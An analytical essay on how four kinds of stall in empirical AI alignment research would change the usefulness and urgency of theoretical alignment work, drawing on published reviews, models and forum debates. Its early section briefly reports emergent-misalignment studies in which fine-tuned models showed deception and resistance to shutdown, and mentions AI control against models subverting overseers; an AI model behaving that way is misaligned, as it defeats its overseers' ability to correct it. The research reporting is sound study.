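# When empirical AI alignment research stalls: four scenarios and what each means for theoretical research

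## Empirical and theoretical alignment research, and what a stall would be

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, even when they become more capable than the people who check their work. A modern AI model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, which can reward something slightly different from what they wanted. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) sets out the difficulties that one school of thought treats as central, following a 2023 list by the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. One is that human values depend on context and are hard to specify formally, so a small error in specifying them could be catastrophic. Another is that an agent pursuing a goal has a reason to resist shutdown or modification, since either could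 keep it from reaching the goal. This makes *corrigibility*, the property of accepting correction, harder to maintain as capability grows.

Most alignment researchers do empirical work, which means they train, test and examine existing models. A much smaller group does theoretical work, using definitions, proofs and conceptual arguments that may or may not later be tested on models. The two kinds of research depend on different things, so theoretical research may be able to continue after an event that stalls empirical research. Four such events are worth planning for: AI capabilities could stop improving; developers or governments could pause or ban the training of new models; researchers could lose access to frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time; or the methods for examining models could stop producing new knowledge. Whether theory then becomes more valuable depends a great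 deal on which of these has happened.

### The experimental loop and its inputs

In an empirical project, researchers form a hypothesis about a model's behaviour or internals, intervene on the model, measure what changes, revise the hypothesis, and repeat.

Work on *emergent misalignment* goes through every step of the loop. A natural first guess is that training a language model on one bad habit gives it only that habit. Researchers tested this by fine-tuning models (training existing models further on a small dataset) on a single antisocial task, and the resulting models had much broader problems. The 2025 edition of Arb Research's annual *Shallow review of technical AI safety* lists deception, resistance to shutdown, harmful advice and extremist sympathies among the effects, although nobody had directly trained or rewarded any of these. To find out why, some researchers looked inside the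 models for features that correspond to a persona. Others tried a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for mild misbehaviour, in the hope that a model that misbehaves on request will not start misbehaving everywhere. Critics have proposed prompt sensitivity as a rival explanation, which another pass through the loop can test.

Researchers can also intervene without training the model. In activation steering, they alter the intermediate values a network computes, then check whether its answer changes as their theory of the network predicts. In red-teaming, they attack a model to find out whether it fails and whether the defences around it hold.

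All of these projects draw on the same five inputs:

- Models that show the behaviour of interest. Nobody can observe how a model hides its abilities from testers before some model is capable of doing so.
- Permission and technical means to examine those models. Asking a chatbot questions takes little more than an account. Fine-tuning takes the developer's cooperation or a copy of the weights, and most work on a model's internals takes the weights.
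- Computing power, both for training variants of a model and for running large numbers of tests.
- Working methods of measurement, meaning tests and instruments whose readings track the property that the researcher cares about.
- Researchers, who may be human or, increasingly, AI systems.

Having more of one input rarely makes up for lacking another. Ten times the computing power does little for a team whose honesty test cannot distinguish an honest model from one that detects the test. Some substitution is possible. A researcher without access to a frontier model can study an open-weight one, which anybody can download, but then has to argue that the result carries over to the stronger system.

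Each of the four scenarios takes away a different input.

| Scenario | Input removed | Do AI capabilities keep advancing? | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities plateau | Models with new behaviour to study | No, or only slightly | Everyone, though existing models remain available |
| Training pause or moratorium | Computing power for large training runs | Mostly not, as far as the halt binds | Developers under the halt, and everyone waiting for their next models |
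| Loss of access to frontier models | Permission and technical means | Yes | Researchers outside the developers |
| Plateau in interpretability or evaluation | Working methods of measurement | Yes | Everyone who relies on the failing method, inside and outside the companies |

A plateau and a pause look alike to a researcher because no stronger model arrives in either case, but they would end differently. During a plateau, computing power is available but using it produces nothing new, so someone has to make a discovery before progress resumes. The next model may already be feasible during a pause, and a political or commercial decision could restart work on it at short notice.

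The third column matters most for theory. In two of the scenarios, the systems that need to be made safe stop getting stronger at about the time empirical research stalls, while in the other two they keep getting stronger. The value of a theoretical result depends on how much it would help and how much would be lost by starting late. That loss depends heavily on whether stronger systems are still arriving every few months.

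None of the four scenarios involves a loss of empirical researchers. A collapse in funding could cause one, but it would affect theorists too, so theoretical research would not remain as an alternative.

### The main kinds of theory

*Agent foundations* studies agency, goals, reasoning and decision in general, without assuming a particular AI architecture. Its researchers hope to learn what an aligned agent would have to be like, including which designs are impossible, and eventually to design systems that stay safe while they reflect on and modify themselves. Classical theory puts the agent outside its world, like a player outside a chessboard, as does AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a rational agent. Work on embedded agency, as *Embedded agency as a lens on LLM systems* describes it, examines where this picture fails for an agent that is part of the environment it reasons about. Agent foundations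 also includes research on corrigibility, on self-modifying agents that keep their goals, and on how different minds could arrive at the same concepts.

*Mathematical theories of how neural networks learn* are meant to explain which structures form in a network during training, and when. One approach uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. If a harmful structure leaves a recognisable trace as it forms, developers could intervene before training ends.

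Theories for estimating a network's behaviour from its weights address a weakness of testing, which is that it can miss rare failures. Suppose a model fails catastrophically on a fraction *p* of inputs. The chance that it passes *n* random tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a tester who sees no failures can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that *p* is below roughly 3/*n*. Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure rate at that confidence takes about three million clean tests, and even those cover only the kinds of input the tester thought to include. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theory organisation, works on "heuristic explanations", which are formal accounts of how a network's weights produce its outputs. According to Arb Research, ARC's current target is a method for predicting a network's outputs that is certifiably at least as accurate as sampling. Such a method could in principle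 reveal a rare failure that no tester has triggered.

Some theoretical research studies how weaker judges can supervise stronger systems, because people will increasingly have to assess work they could not do themselves. In debate, the best-known proposal, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. The proposal relies on the assumption that, in the limit, a true claim is easier to defend convincingly than a false one. In related work on asymptotic guarantees, researchers try to prove that a safety process will meet a stated specification if it has enough good human data, training time and network capacity, though such a proof would not establish how much is enough.

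Whether a researcher prefers these routes to experiments depends largely on how closely they expect today's models to resemble the dangerous ones. Arb Research lists the assumptions behind *iterative alignment*, which adjusts models by optimising their outputs. These are roughly that language models are not very dangerous, that progress is smooth, and that a model is unlikely to deceive its overseers successfully on a first attempt. If they all hold, lessons from one generation of models should carry over to the next, and there is little need for theory.

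Theorists tend to work on harder versions of the alignment problem than empirical researchers do. Arb Research labels most agendas by the difficulty of the alignment problem they address. It labels six of the nine agendas it groups as theory "worst-case" and the other three "pessimistic", while it labels iterative alignment "average". One of the nine, High-Actuation Spaces, is motivated by the worry that current tools for reading and steering a network's internals would not transfer to an AI built on a different computational substrate. However, AI control, which develops ways to get useful work out of models that may be trying to subvert their overseers, is largely experimental and also aims at the worst case.

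Experiments and theory can also fail for the same reason. *Embedded agency as a lens on LLM systems* supports investment in several empirical programmes that would put safety guardrails around language models, but expresses doubt that strong assurances are possible for a system that nobody designed to be formally verifiable, or that they would arrive in time. Both doubts apply equally to theorists' attempts to prove something about the same system.

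### How large the two fields are

Theoretical alignment research is a much smaller field than empirical research, although nobody knows its size precisely. Arb Research estimates that iterative alignment has more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense", mostly in the post-training teams of AI companies. It estimates more than 100 each for safeguards (the filters and monitors around a deployed model) and for capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. Eight of the nine theory agendas have an estimate. The learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's programme for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, has three people. Asymptotic guarantees has five to ten, and the other six have between one and ten each.

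The eight theory agendas together have between 14 and 73 people, while the three large empirical ones have at least 700, so there are between ten and fifty experimenters for every theorist.

The exact ratio is uncertain. Agent foundations is the only theory agenda without an estimate, the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and some researchers appear under more than one agenda. Arb Research also places some theoretical work under other headings. Singular learning theory sits within an interpretability agenda of 10 to 50 people, guaranteed-safe AI (which seeks quantitative guarantees that an AI's outputs meet a formal specification) has 10 to 100, and game theory for multiple AIs has about 10. Counting all of these as theory raises the theory total to between 44 and 233 and lowers the ratio to between three and sixteen to one. This overstates theory's share, because much of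 that work is experiment or engineering and the empirical total still omits dozens of smaller agendas. However, a reader who regards most post-training as product development would remove many of the 500, which would lower the ratio. About ten to one seems a fair central guess.

Theoretical research has a larger share of publications than of headcount, probably because much of what post-training teams do goes into products and never becomes a paper. *Theory*, the review's page on the nine agendas, lists 65 papers, about 8 percent of the roughly 800 links in the whole review. Ten of the 65 are on agent foundations. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) lists 34 papers on capability evaluations alone.

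The figures cover the year to 30 November 2025. *Methodology*, Arb Research's account of how it compiled the review, puts the field's growth at around 20 percent a year, so both groups were probably larger by late 2026. That rate covers the whole field, so it gives no reason to think the balance between them has changed. *Methodology* also acknowledges that the review mostly captures work that is far enough along to write up. This probably leads the review to undercount theory more than experiment, since a conceptual project can go years without a publishable result.

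### Telling a stall from a slow month

A stall here means a period in which further effort in empirical alignment research yields little new knowledge about the systems that matter. The definition mentions effort because output can fall for other reasons. If half the researchers in an area leave for other work, its output will fall, but that isn't evidence that the remaining questions have become harder to answer. The condition about systems is at least as important, because researchers could keep publishing sound papers throughout a stall about a three-year-old model that nobody uses.

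This makes the number of papers a poor indicator. Arb Research's review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, and its compilers attribute the latest jump to both a harder search and growth in the field. Knowledge about frontier models may not have grown as much. A better indicator is whether recent findings hold up on the newest models and give developers a reason to change what they do. If several rounds of findings do neither while the effort continues, the field has a problem.

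One bad month is weak evidence of a stall. Experiments take weeks or months to run and check, and research agendas often end while the field continues; Arb Research keeps a "graveyard" of inactive ones. New agendas can also grow quickly, as emergent misalignment did. Before calling a slowdown a stall, it makes sense to wait until researchers have tried the obvious substitutes for whatever is missing, such as a different model or method, and those have failed too. That probably takes at least several months. Pauses are an exception because their cause, and often their planned length, is public from the first day. A two-week halt at one company is an interruption, but an enforced ban with no end date should be treated as a likely stall as soon as it takes effect, even though experimenters could keep working with existing models for some time.

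A stall may also affect only some researchers. If a developer closes its strongest model to outsiders, university groups could go a year without learning anything new about frontier systems while the developer's own staff learn a great deal. Outsiders may then think the whole field has stalled, since the staff have no general obligation to publish. Arb Research uses only public information and says that its picture is off by an unknown factor as a result. The difference matters to theorists because in a field-wide stall, nobody has run the experiment that would refute a theory, and nobody is about to. If only outsiders have lost access, a company may already have run it, and persuading the company to share the result could save years of work on a false assumption.

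## How a stall changes the urgency and the usefulness of theory

A stall in experiments can change both the *usefulness* and the *urgency* of a theoretical project. Usefulness is the theory's expected contribution to the safety of the AI systems that people eventually build. Urgency is the part of that contribution that would be lost if the work started later. During a long moratorium, more useful work does not necessarily need to start sooner.

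### A simple model

Theory makes an AI system safer only if several conditions all hold, so its usefulness is roughly a product:

Usefulness ≈ P(lead time < time available) × P(empirical methods alone fall short) × P(the theory fits the systems built) × P(developers use it) × benefit

Lead time is the time from the start of a line of theory to a result that developers can use. Time available is the time left before someone builds AI systems whose misalignment nobody could correct afterwards. Each probability is estimated given that the earlier conditions hold. The benefit is how much safer the systems become if all the conditions hold. Urgency is how much the product of the probabilities and the benefit shrinks if the same work starts a year later.

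This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured any of the terms. But it helps to separate disagreements that otherwise run together.

Suppose a theory's lead time is equally likely to fall anywhere between 2 and 12 years. If *T* years are available, and *T* lies in that range, the first factor is (*T* − 2)/10. Suppose also that three years are available without a pause, and that a pause adds its full length.

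| Case | Years available | First factor, starting now | First factor, starting a year late | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 3 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Six-week delay | 3.1 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Two-year pause | 5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Twenty-year moratorium | 23 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A long moratorium makes theory most useful but least urgent. A six-week delay, about as long as one that occurred in 2026, barely changes anything. A two-year pause triples the first factor, and a twenty-year moratorium multiplies it by ten. During a twenty-year moratorium, a theorist can also start a year late without losing anything, because even the slowest project finishes with years to spare.

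A late start loses 0.10 in each of the first three rows. With three years available, that is all the project had to lose, while with five it is only a third. With less than two years available, the first factor is zero no matter when the work starts, so theory of this kind is neither useful nor urgent.

The other factors keep all these values low. If those factors are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, theory delivers half a percent of its potential benefit with three years available and 5 percent under the moratorium.

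The last row also assumes that the moratorium is sure to last. Suppose instead that it has a 10 percent chance of collapsing each year, and that three years remain once it does. The first factor is then about 0.7, and starting a year late loses about 0.06, more than half of the loss with no moratorium. A moratorium that might collapse therefore makes theory much more useful while leaving it fairly urgent.

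### Time helps only if research is productive enough

The range of 2 to 12 years is a guess, and the value of a pause depends heavily on it, especially for a short pause. If every lead time were twice as long, between 4 and 24 years, a two-year pause would raise the first factor from zero to only 0.05, while a twenty-year moratorium would still raise it to 0.95.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, models the same problem for safety research in general. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the monthly chance of catastrophe from every later AI model. A regulator wants to limit both that chance and the delay to development.

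In Gan's numerical scenario, the most capable model would, without protection, be about 57 times as dangerous as the regulator allows. Safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times to close that gap. If the company puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and closing the gap takes at least 17.2 months. Development would last 18 months at full speed, and the regulator tolerates 12 months of delay, leaving 30 months in total. The regulator can therefore keep its limits on both danger and delay only if safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes. At half the assumed productivity, closing the gap would take more than 34 months, longer than the 30 available.

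Gan took the scenario's numbers from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he notes that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these units. The uncertainty is probably greater for theory. In his scenario, safety knowledge accumulates smoothly, so each month adds some protection, but a proof with a missing step may add none. Computing power is also a poor predictor of how fast a theorist will find the right definition.

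### A stall moves the other terms too

More time for theory usually means more time for experiments. If a pause or a capabilities plateau gives empirical researchers years to study models that have stopped changing, the chance that their methods alone fall short may go down. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on AI strategy, similarly argues that when advanced AI arrives later, governments and other institutions have longer to notice the risk of AI takeover and spend money on it, so the world is more likely to deal with it without any particular person's help. If a long moratorium lowers the second term from 0.5 to 0.3, the tenfold gain from the first term shrinks to sixfold. But when interpretability or evaluation stops working while models keep improving, the second term rises and nobody gets extra time.

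The third term, fit, tends to be lower the further away the dangerous systems are. Toby Ord calls the reason nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Someone who spends a decade making a certain kind of AI safe may learn afterwards that the danger came from something else, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord considers it plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later.

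He was writing when expert surveys put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. Nearsightedness matters much less for a theorist with three years, but a twenty-year moratorium would make it matter more again. In the worked example, waiting a year under such a moratorium loses no lead time. If waiting also helps the theorist aim the work better, urgency becomes negative and the theorist should wait.

This would be a bad rule to apply to all theoretical work. Ord exempts work that sets the direction of later research, trains people or attracts more of them, because its benefits grow the earlier it happens. He also mentions serial depth, meaning that some research has stages that must be done in sequence, however many people work on it. He is least sure of this exception, and the business examples he knows of suggest a head start of a couple of years at most. Deep theory could easily need more than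 that. Forethought likewise cautions that postponing work that is useful only on long timelines can do harm. It would therefore be sensible to spend the first year of a moratorium more on deciding which theoretical questions matter and teaching people to work on them than on elaborating a theory of whatever networks exist at the time.

The benefit may change too, though probably by less. In a note it describes as rough, Forethought estimates the value of the future if humanity avoids an AI takeover. It puts that value 30 to 50 percent higher if AI research is fully automated by 2035 than if this happens by 2027, and 55 to 90 percent higher than if it happens by 2045. The estimate is lower for 2045 mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence. The estimates do not apply directly to a moratorium, since a ban that also bound China would make that less of a concern. Even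 at face value, they change the benefit by less than a factor of two.

### Diminishing returns

The worked example assumes that a theory is worthless until somebody completes it. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, makes nearly the opposite assumption and gets nearly the opposite result about time. He considers problems whose difficulty is so uncertain that the chance of solving them rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work done. An extra unit of work then raises that chance by an amount proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is all the work that anyone will have done before the deadline. With less time, people do less total work, so each unit raises the chance of a solution by more.

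He uses this to compare safety work for the case in which human-level AI arrives within 20 years (S) with work for the case in which it arrives in the five decades after that (L). The ratio of their values is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

where p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work is to it, and r is the total work that people will do on it. Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which makes work on the early case about three times as valuable, although his colleagues thought that case much less likely. A second version, in which work now attracts more work later, reverses the order and favours the later case by about one and a half to one. There were only five guesses for most of the quantities, and they differed enough to change the answer.

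Under the 1/*x* rule, a long moratorium makes each additional theorist less important. If the number of theorists stays constant, 23 years contain nearly eight times as many researcher-years as three years, so one more researcher-year adds about an eighth as much. That would cancel most of the tenfold gain from the first factor. The effect would be stronger if stalled experimenters moved into theory. There are about ten experimenters for every theorist, so if only a tenth of them moved, the number of theorists would roughly double.

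The better model depends on the kind of theory. The value of a proof that some safety property is impossible, or of a certified method for estimating rare failures, is close to all-or-nothing, whereas clearer concepts can help before anyone has a theorem. The threshold model is also better for judging whether a whole research programme can finish in time, and Cotton-Barratt's for estimating what one more person adds to it. A moratorium could make theorists far more likely to solve their problem and still be a poor reason for any given experimenter to join them.

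### Absolute and comparative value

A stall can also make theory a better use of a researcher's time than experiments without making theory more useful in absolute terms. Suppose a year of a researcher's work produces 5 units of safety through experiments or 2 through theory, and a stall then cuts the output of experiments to 1. The researcher should now switch to theory, but theory still produces only 2 units. Switching reduces the loss from the stall from 4 units to 3.

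After a stall in empirical research, theory would account for a larger share of new results. This would not show that theorists had become more productive or had been right all along about the limits of experiments, though funders might draw either conclusion.

The distinction also affects who should switch. An experimenter who is a third as good at theory as a trained theorist would produce about 0.7 units after moving, less than the 1 unit still available from experiments. A student who could train for either should choose theory, but should also consider how long the stall will last, because training that takes longer than the stall would prepare them for conditions that have ended. If a year spent on policy or ordinary security engineering produces 3 units, both should consider that first.

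Loss of access probably has the most purely comparative effect. It gives university researchers good reason to consider theory over experiments, but doesn't make the theory any more likely to be finished in time. Theory may even become less useful, since outsiders have a harder time checking whether it fits the newest systems. A pause raises theory's absolute value by giving researchers more time to develop it. The comparative effect for an individual could be small at first, because experiments on existing models stay productive for a while.

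### The exchange about PIBBSS

*Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024) makes an argument about funding that covers several of these cases. In it, Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of the alignment research training programme MATS, explains his $25,000 grant to PIBBSS, a programme that brings academics from other disciplines into AI safety. He describes PIBBSS as mainly supporting "blue sky" research. Some of this research, he writes, has a low chance of paying off but might be critical if alignment turns out harder than he expects, or if more time remains before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work.

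In the discussion under *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a commenter whom another participant calls James doubted this. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. James argued that a slow takeoff makes alignment much easier and that all the prominent approaches depend on one. Even if theorists did good work in agent foundations, he wrote, developers would still use the easier methods, and the outcome would depend on whether takeoff was in fact slow. He allowed two exceptions but thought both unlikely. Researchers might find evidence of a fast takeoff compelling enough to make developers stop, or theorists might find a method so good that developers preferred it even in a slow takeoff.

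James was disputing the model's fourth factor, whether developers would use the theory. More time doesn't weaken that objection, because a finished theory that nobody adopts has little value whether it took three years or twenty.

Kidd replied that agent foundations seemed most useful to him in two situations. One was an AGI winter, a long period without much progress towards AGI, which would leave time to design highly reliable agents. In the other, developers build early AI systems that are good enough to help with alignment, governments or developers impose a moratorium on superintelligence work, and the AI systems then try to solve superintelligence alignment quickly. Existing agent foundations work would help the human overseers evaluate what those systems produced. Both situations change the first factor, and the second also changes the fourth, because the overseers would need the theory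 for their own work.

James agreed that theory was more useful in these situations than in the one he had imagined, and he found the supervision argument the most persuasive. He thought its strength depended on whether the remaining work needs new concepts or mostly routine labour with existing ones, and on how fast people lose the ability to judge concepts more advanced than their own. He was unsure about both, so he was hesitant to rely on the argument.

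He argued that plans that take a long time to produce results become attractive once a moratorium makes the extra time certain, and that until then, while the decisive period still looks close, people should hold off on them. The worked example supports him surprisingly well. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a secure twenty-year moratorium begins within the next year, and that otherwise three years remain. For a project that starts now, the first factor averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. For a project that starts only if the moratorium does, it is 0.20. The difference of 0.08 comes entirely from the case without a moratorium. The prospect of a long ban therefore makes theory more useful, but it is not a reason to start before the ban arrives.

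With a two-year pause, by contrast, waiting a year would reduce the project's value by a third. Waiting also depends on trained theorists being available when the work starts.

Nora Ammann, a member of the theoretical camp who had co-founded and led PIBBSS, said in the same discussion that she had seen many appealing theoretical projects come to nothing because they lacked contact with experiments that could guide their next steps. If that is typical, an empirical stall makes theory look like the obvious alternative but also lengthens the time theory needs to produce useful results.

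### Unfinished theory and AI researchers

The model so far assumes that people do all the theoretical work themselves. Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that AI systems capable of alignment research could later take over some of it, and that research done now gives people more directions to hand to them. Even a hopelessly incomplete agenda can guide such a system's work, and without one people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what matters. The better people already understand a line of research, the better they can direct an AI to pursue it. So it makes sense to clarify agent foundations and decision theory now, even if human researchers alone would need decades to make them practical.

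The argument doesn't assume that AGI is far off. It changes the first factor because theorists now only have to get far enough for an AI system to take over the work, rather than finish it in the time available.

A variation on the worked example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that reaching the handover point takes a quarter of the full lead time, so between 0.5 and 3 years, and that AI researchers then need six months. If three years are available, theorists have two and a half years to reach the handover point, and they succeed with probability 0.8. If *q* is the chance that AI systems then take up the theory and complete it correctly, the first factor is about 0.8*q*. Starting a year late halves it to 0.4*q*. On this view, theory can still be useful under a short deadline, and the deadline makes it quite urgent.

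Charbel-Raphaël, replying to the post, agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing but thought that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful. He didn't derive the number. In the example, ample time gives a first factor of 1, so a tenfold cut corresponds to a *q* of one in eight. If *q* were one in two, usefulness would fall by a factor of only two and a half. The size of the cut therefore depends heavily on how good AI systems are at conceptual research.

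His stated reasons mostly concern other terms in the model, though. One is about comparative value, since time spent on deep theory is time not spent on monitoring or interpreting existing systems, or on policy. He also doubted that agent foundations is heading in the right direction, which is the third factor. And he suggested that a flawed theory could entrench bad ideas in the AI systems that continue it, so the benefit might be negative. This last reason seems the most serious, because a faster AI researcher would make the harm worse. He also suspected motivated reasoning, since theorists naturally look for arguments that keep their work relevant. That is a fair reason to examine the argument closely, but it doesn't change any of the model's terms.

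Several other commenters asked whether anyone would set AI researchers to work on the theory. Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that a company's leaders, or AI systems they defer to, would have to choose the direction, and concluded that theorists should work on their credibility. John Wentworth disagreed, arguing that outsiders can direct the models themselves as long as one leading developer sells access, so theorists should learn to use AI researchers well. Lucas Teixeira answered that companies would keep most of their computing power for their own research, leaving outside projects too slow to matter. Wentworth doubted that computing power would limit alignment research much.

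For handed-over theory, then, *q* depends partly on access. If developers withhold their strongest models, Wentworth's route is unavailable and Jurkovic's advice applies instead. A theorist outside the companies would then have to persuade someone inside to devote computing power to a half-finished idea.

Another commenter, Mis-Understandings, said that before the handover people would need a way to verify an approach, so that they could safely delegate it, and early information about whether it could work at all. People should probably trust the good faith of AI researchers less than that of human colleagues, so work that is hard to judge is poorly suited to delegation. A theorist who expects to have three years might therefore do better to state precisely what a correct answer would look like than to extend an existing proof slightly.

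## What theoretical research itself needs in order to progress

The worked example treats a theory's lead time as independent of what experimenters do, which can't be quite right. Theoretical research needs evidence to correct its mistakes and people able to do the work, and AI systems increasingly help with it. A stall in experiments could reduce some of these inputs and increase others, which could change the lead time.

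### Correction by evidence

A theorist can make an invalid inference, or can start from definitions and assumptions that don't describe the thing the theorist cares about. Other mathematicians, or a proof-checking program, can catch an invalid inference without looking at any AI system. Unsuitable definitions and assumptions are harder to catch, because a theorem about agents can be valid and still not apply to any agent that anyone builds.

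The AI safety researcher Connor Leahy thinks that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they regularly check them against reality. If an argument has 30 steps and a careful theorist gets each step right 95 percent of the time, the whole argument will be correct only about 21 percent of the time. An experiment after every tenth step could reveal an early mistake before the theorist builds 20 more steps on it.

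In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) defends working without experiments. He spends his time reading mathematics, formulating conjectures and trying to prove them, and he has never felt that he needed an experiment next. He thinks researchers already have enough information about agents but don't yet understand it. Anyone who has lived among people for decades has seen a great deal of agency, he argues, whereas everyday observation could not have singled out the right theory of matter in chemistry.

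Altair takes the theory of computation as his model. What a computer can compute does not depend on what it is made of, so once mathematicians had a good definition of computation, they could answer important questions about it without studying machines further. Altair thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have done this, long before anyone invented the transistor, but he doubts that Archimedes could have, since nothing in Archimedes' life would have led him to the right concepts.

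A long anonymous comment under the essay, which quotes Leahy, disputes the analogy. Computation may be unusually easy to formalise, and nobody knows yet whether agency is similar. Mateusz Bagiński, who found the essay partly persuasive, suggested that agency might be more like the subjects of complex systems research, where people can prove some neat results but have to observe or simulate much of the behaviour. The anonymous critic also pointed out that a correct theory can be useless. For example, an algorithm may run in polynomial time, which theorists usually count as efficient, but have constants so large that nobody can use it.

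The critic's most damaging point, I-don't-need-data claims aside, is that at least one relevant fact is missing.

Nobody knows how much the systems that need aligning will behave like agents. People behave like agents in some respects and not in others, and researchers can study both people and current AI models. Altair wrote in August 2025 that existing models did not display the phenomenon he wanted to understand. That is probably less true now, because coding agents have improved rapidly since then.

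Altair may also have the history wrong. He described Alan Turing as trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. One commenter's impression was that Turing's practical work on machines came out of his theoretical work. Another recalled from a biography that Turing had designed the theory to solve a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert. Altair said he was not very confident of his version. His main point still holds, because Turing needed no experiments. But the correction weakens the analogy, because Turing had a precise question and could tell when he had answered it, whereas agent foundations researchers are still looking for theirs.

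Altair's later replies narrow the disagreement a good deal. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and he intends to apply a theory once he has one that makes strong claims. After more than three years of work he did not yet have one, and he expected it might take a few more. He also wants the theory to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Another commenter, Cole Wyeth, gave a small example of such a prediction. Using ideas from the theory of universal prediction, he expected language models to predict sequences from a certain idealised distribution reasonably well without extra training, and he reported that they did.

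The effect of an experimental stall depends on how far along a theory is. A theorist still looking for the right definitions loses little in the first few years, but one who has a definition and wants to test whether it fits real systems could lose a great deal, unless existing models are good enough for the test. Nora Ammann has seen theoretical projects come to nothing for lack of contact with experiments, which suggests that many projects reach this second stage sooner than theorists expect.

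### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, is a good example of a result that needed no AI model. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner immediately sees every logical consequence of its beliefs, but real reasoners don't. A mathematician can be fairly confident in a conjecture without a proof, and the paper gives an account of what it means to hold such beliefs well.

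The *logical induction criterion* is defined using a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, and the reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell a share. Each day, a program that searches for proofs publishes more theorems, and the reasoner sets new prices. The reasoner satisfies the criterion if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit these prices. A trader exploits them if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible winnings grow without limit. Losses and winnings are possible if they would result from some assignment of true and false to the statements that is consistent with the theorems published so far.

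This condition implies that the reasoner's probabilities converge over time and that it learns to recognise patterns among statements before it can prove them. For example, if no efficient method can predict very distant digits of pi, the reasoner's probability that such a digit is a 7 approaches 10 percent. Garrabrant and colleagues also described an algorithm that satisfies the criterion, which proves that a computer could in principle reason this way.

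This gives an engineer a precise standard for reasoning with limited computing power, and the knowledge that it can be met. The algorithm itself is far too slow for practical use. Its guarantees hold eventually, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and they cover only what a reasoner believes, not what it wants.

An engineer also cannot use the criterion to test a language model. A reasoner that satisfies it will still satisfy it after someone changes its prices on any finite number of days. Every real test covers a finite number of days, so no test could show that a system violates the criterion. Mathematicians can check the proofs without experiments, but no experiment could show whether the criterion, as it stands, describes the systems developers will build. A theorist would first have to derive a version with definite time limits.

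### MIRI's change of course

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Garrabrant worked, parted ways in 2024 with its agent foundations team, which Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) explained that rapid progress in AI capabilities had made both men increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. The leadership had first considered giving the team a different focus, or turning it into an independent group that MIRI would sponsor with restricted funding. In a January strategy update, MIRI (2024) had already judged it very unlikely that the alignment field as a whole would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction.

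MIRI's stated reason concerns the first factor in the model, whether lead time is shorter than the time available. It doesn't imply that agent foundations was the wrong kind of theory. It doesn't rule out the feedback objection either, since a team that was slow because nothing corrected its mistakes would also have seemed too slow to meet the deadline.

The closure itself took time away from research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) reported that much of his research time in the first half of the year had gone into the decision process, and later into grant applications and job hunting. A funder who closes a theory group because time looks short cannot expect it to resume at full speed as soon as a moratorium begins.

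Several members of the old MIRI team are working together again at Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in 2026. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen announced that he, Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni would continue research there in the spirit of the MIRI team. They are working on the nature of concepts, on trust and legitimacy, and on better foundations for game theory. Like MIRI, Gillen thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if developers build superintelligence soon, and he gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race towards it. He and MIRI's leaders disagree mainly about whether to continue some theoretical research anyway.

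### Whether displaced experimenters would help

A stall would leave many experimenters looking for other work, and if even a small share of them moved into theory, the number of theorists could double. Cotton-Barratt's rule for diminishing returns treats the newcomers' work as interchangeable with everyone else's.

Soares doubts that alignment researchers "stack" in this way, meaning that four times as many of them would finish the job in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, a newcomer with enough vision to lead research pursues a new direction and doesn't speed up anyone already there. Yudkowsky's and Paul Christiano's programmes had no synergy, and John Wentworth's arrival did not really speed up either of them. Soares thinks that like-minded colleagues and good support might make one of these leaders about twice as fast. He tried several ways of getting leading researchers to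 stack, and none worked.

In his simplest illustration, every leader's approach eventually succeeds but takes 30 years, so adding leaders saves no time. He acknowledges that real approaches take different amounts of time, so new ones help at least a little.

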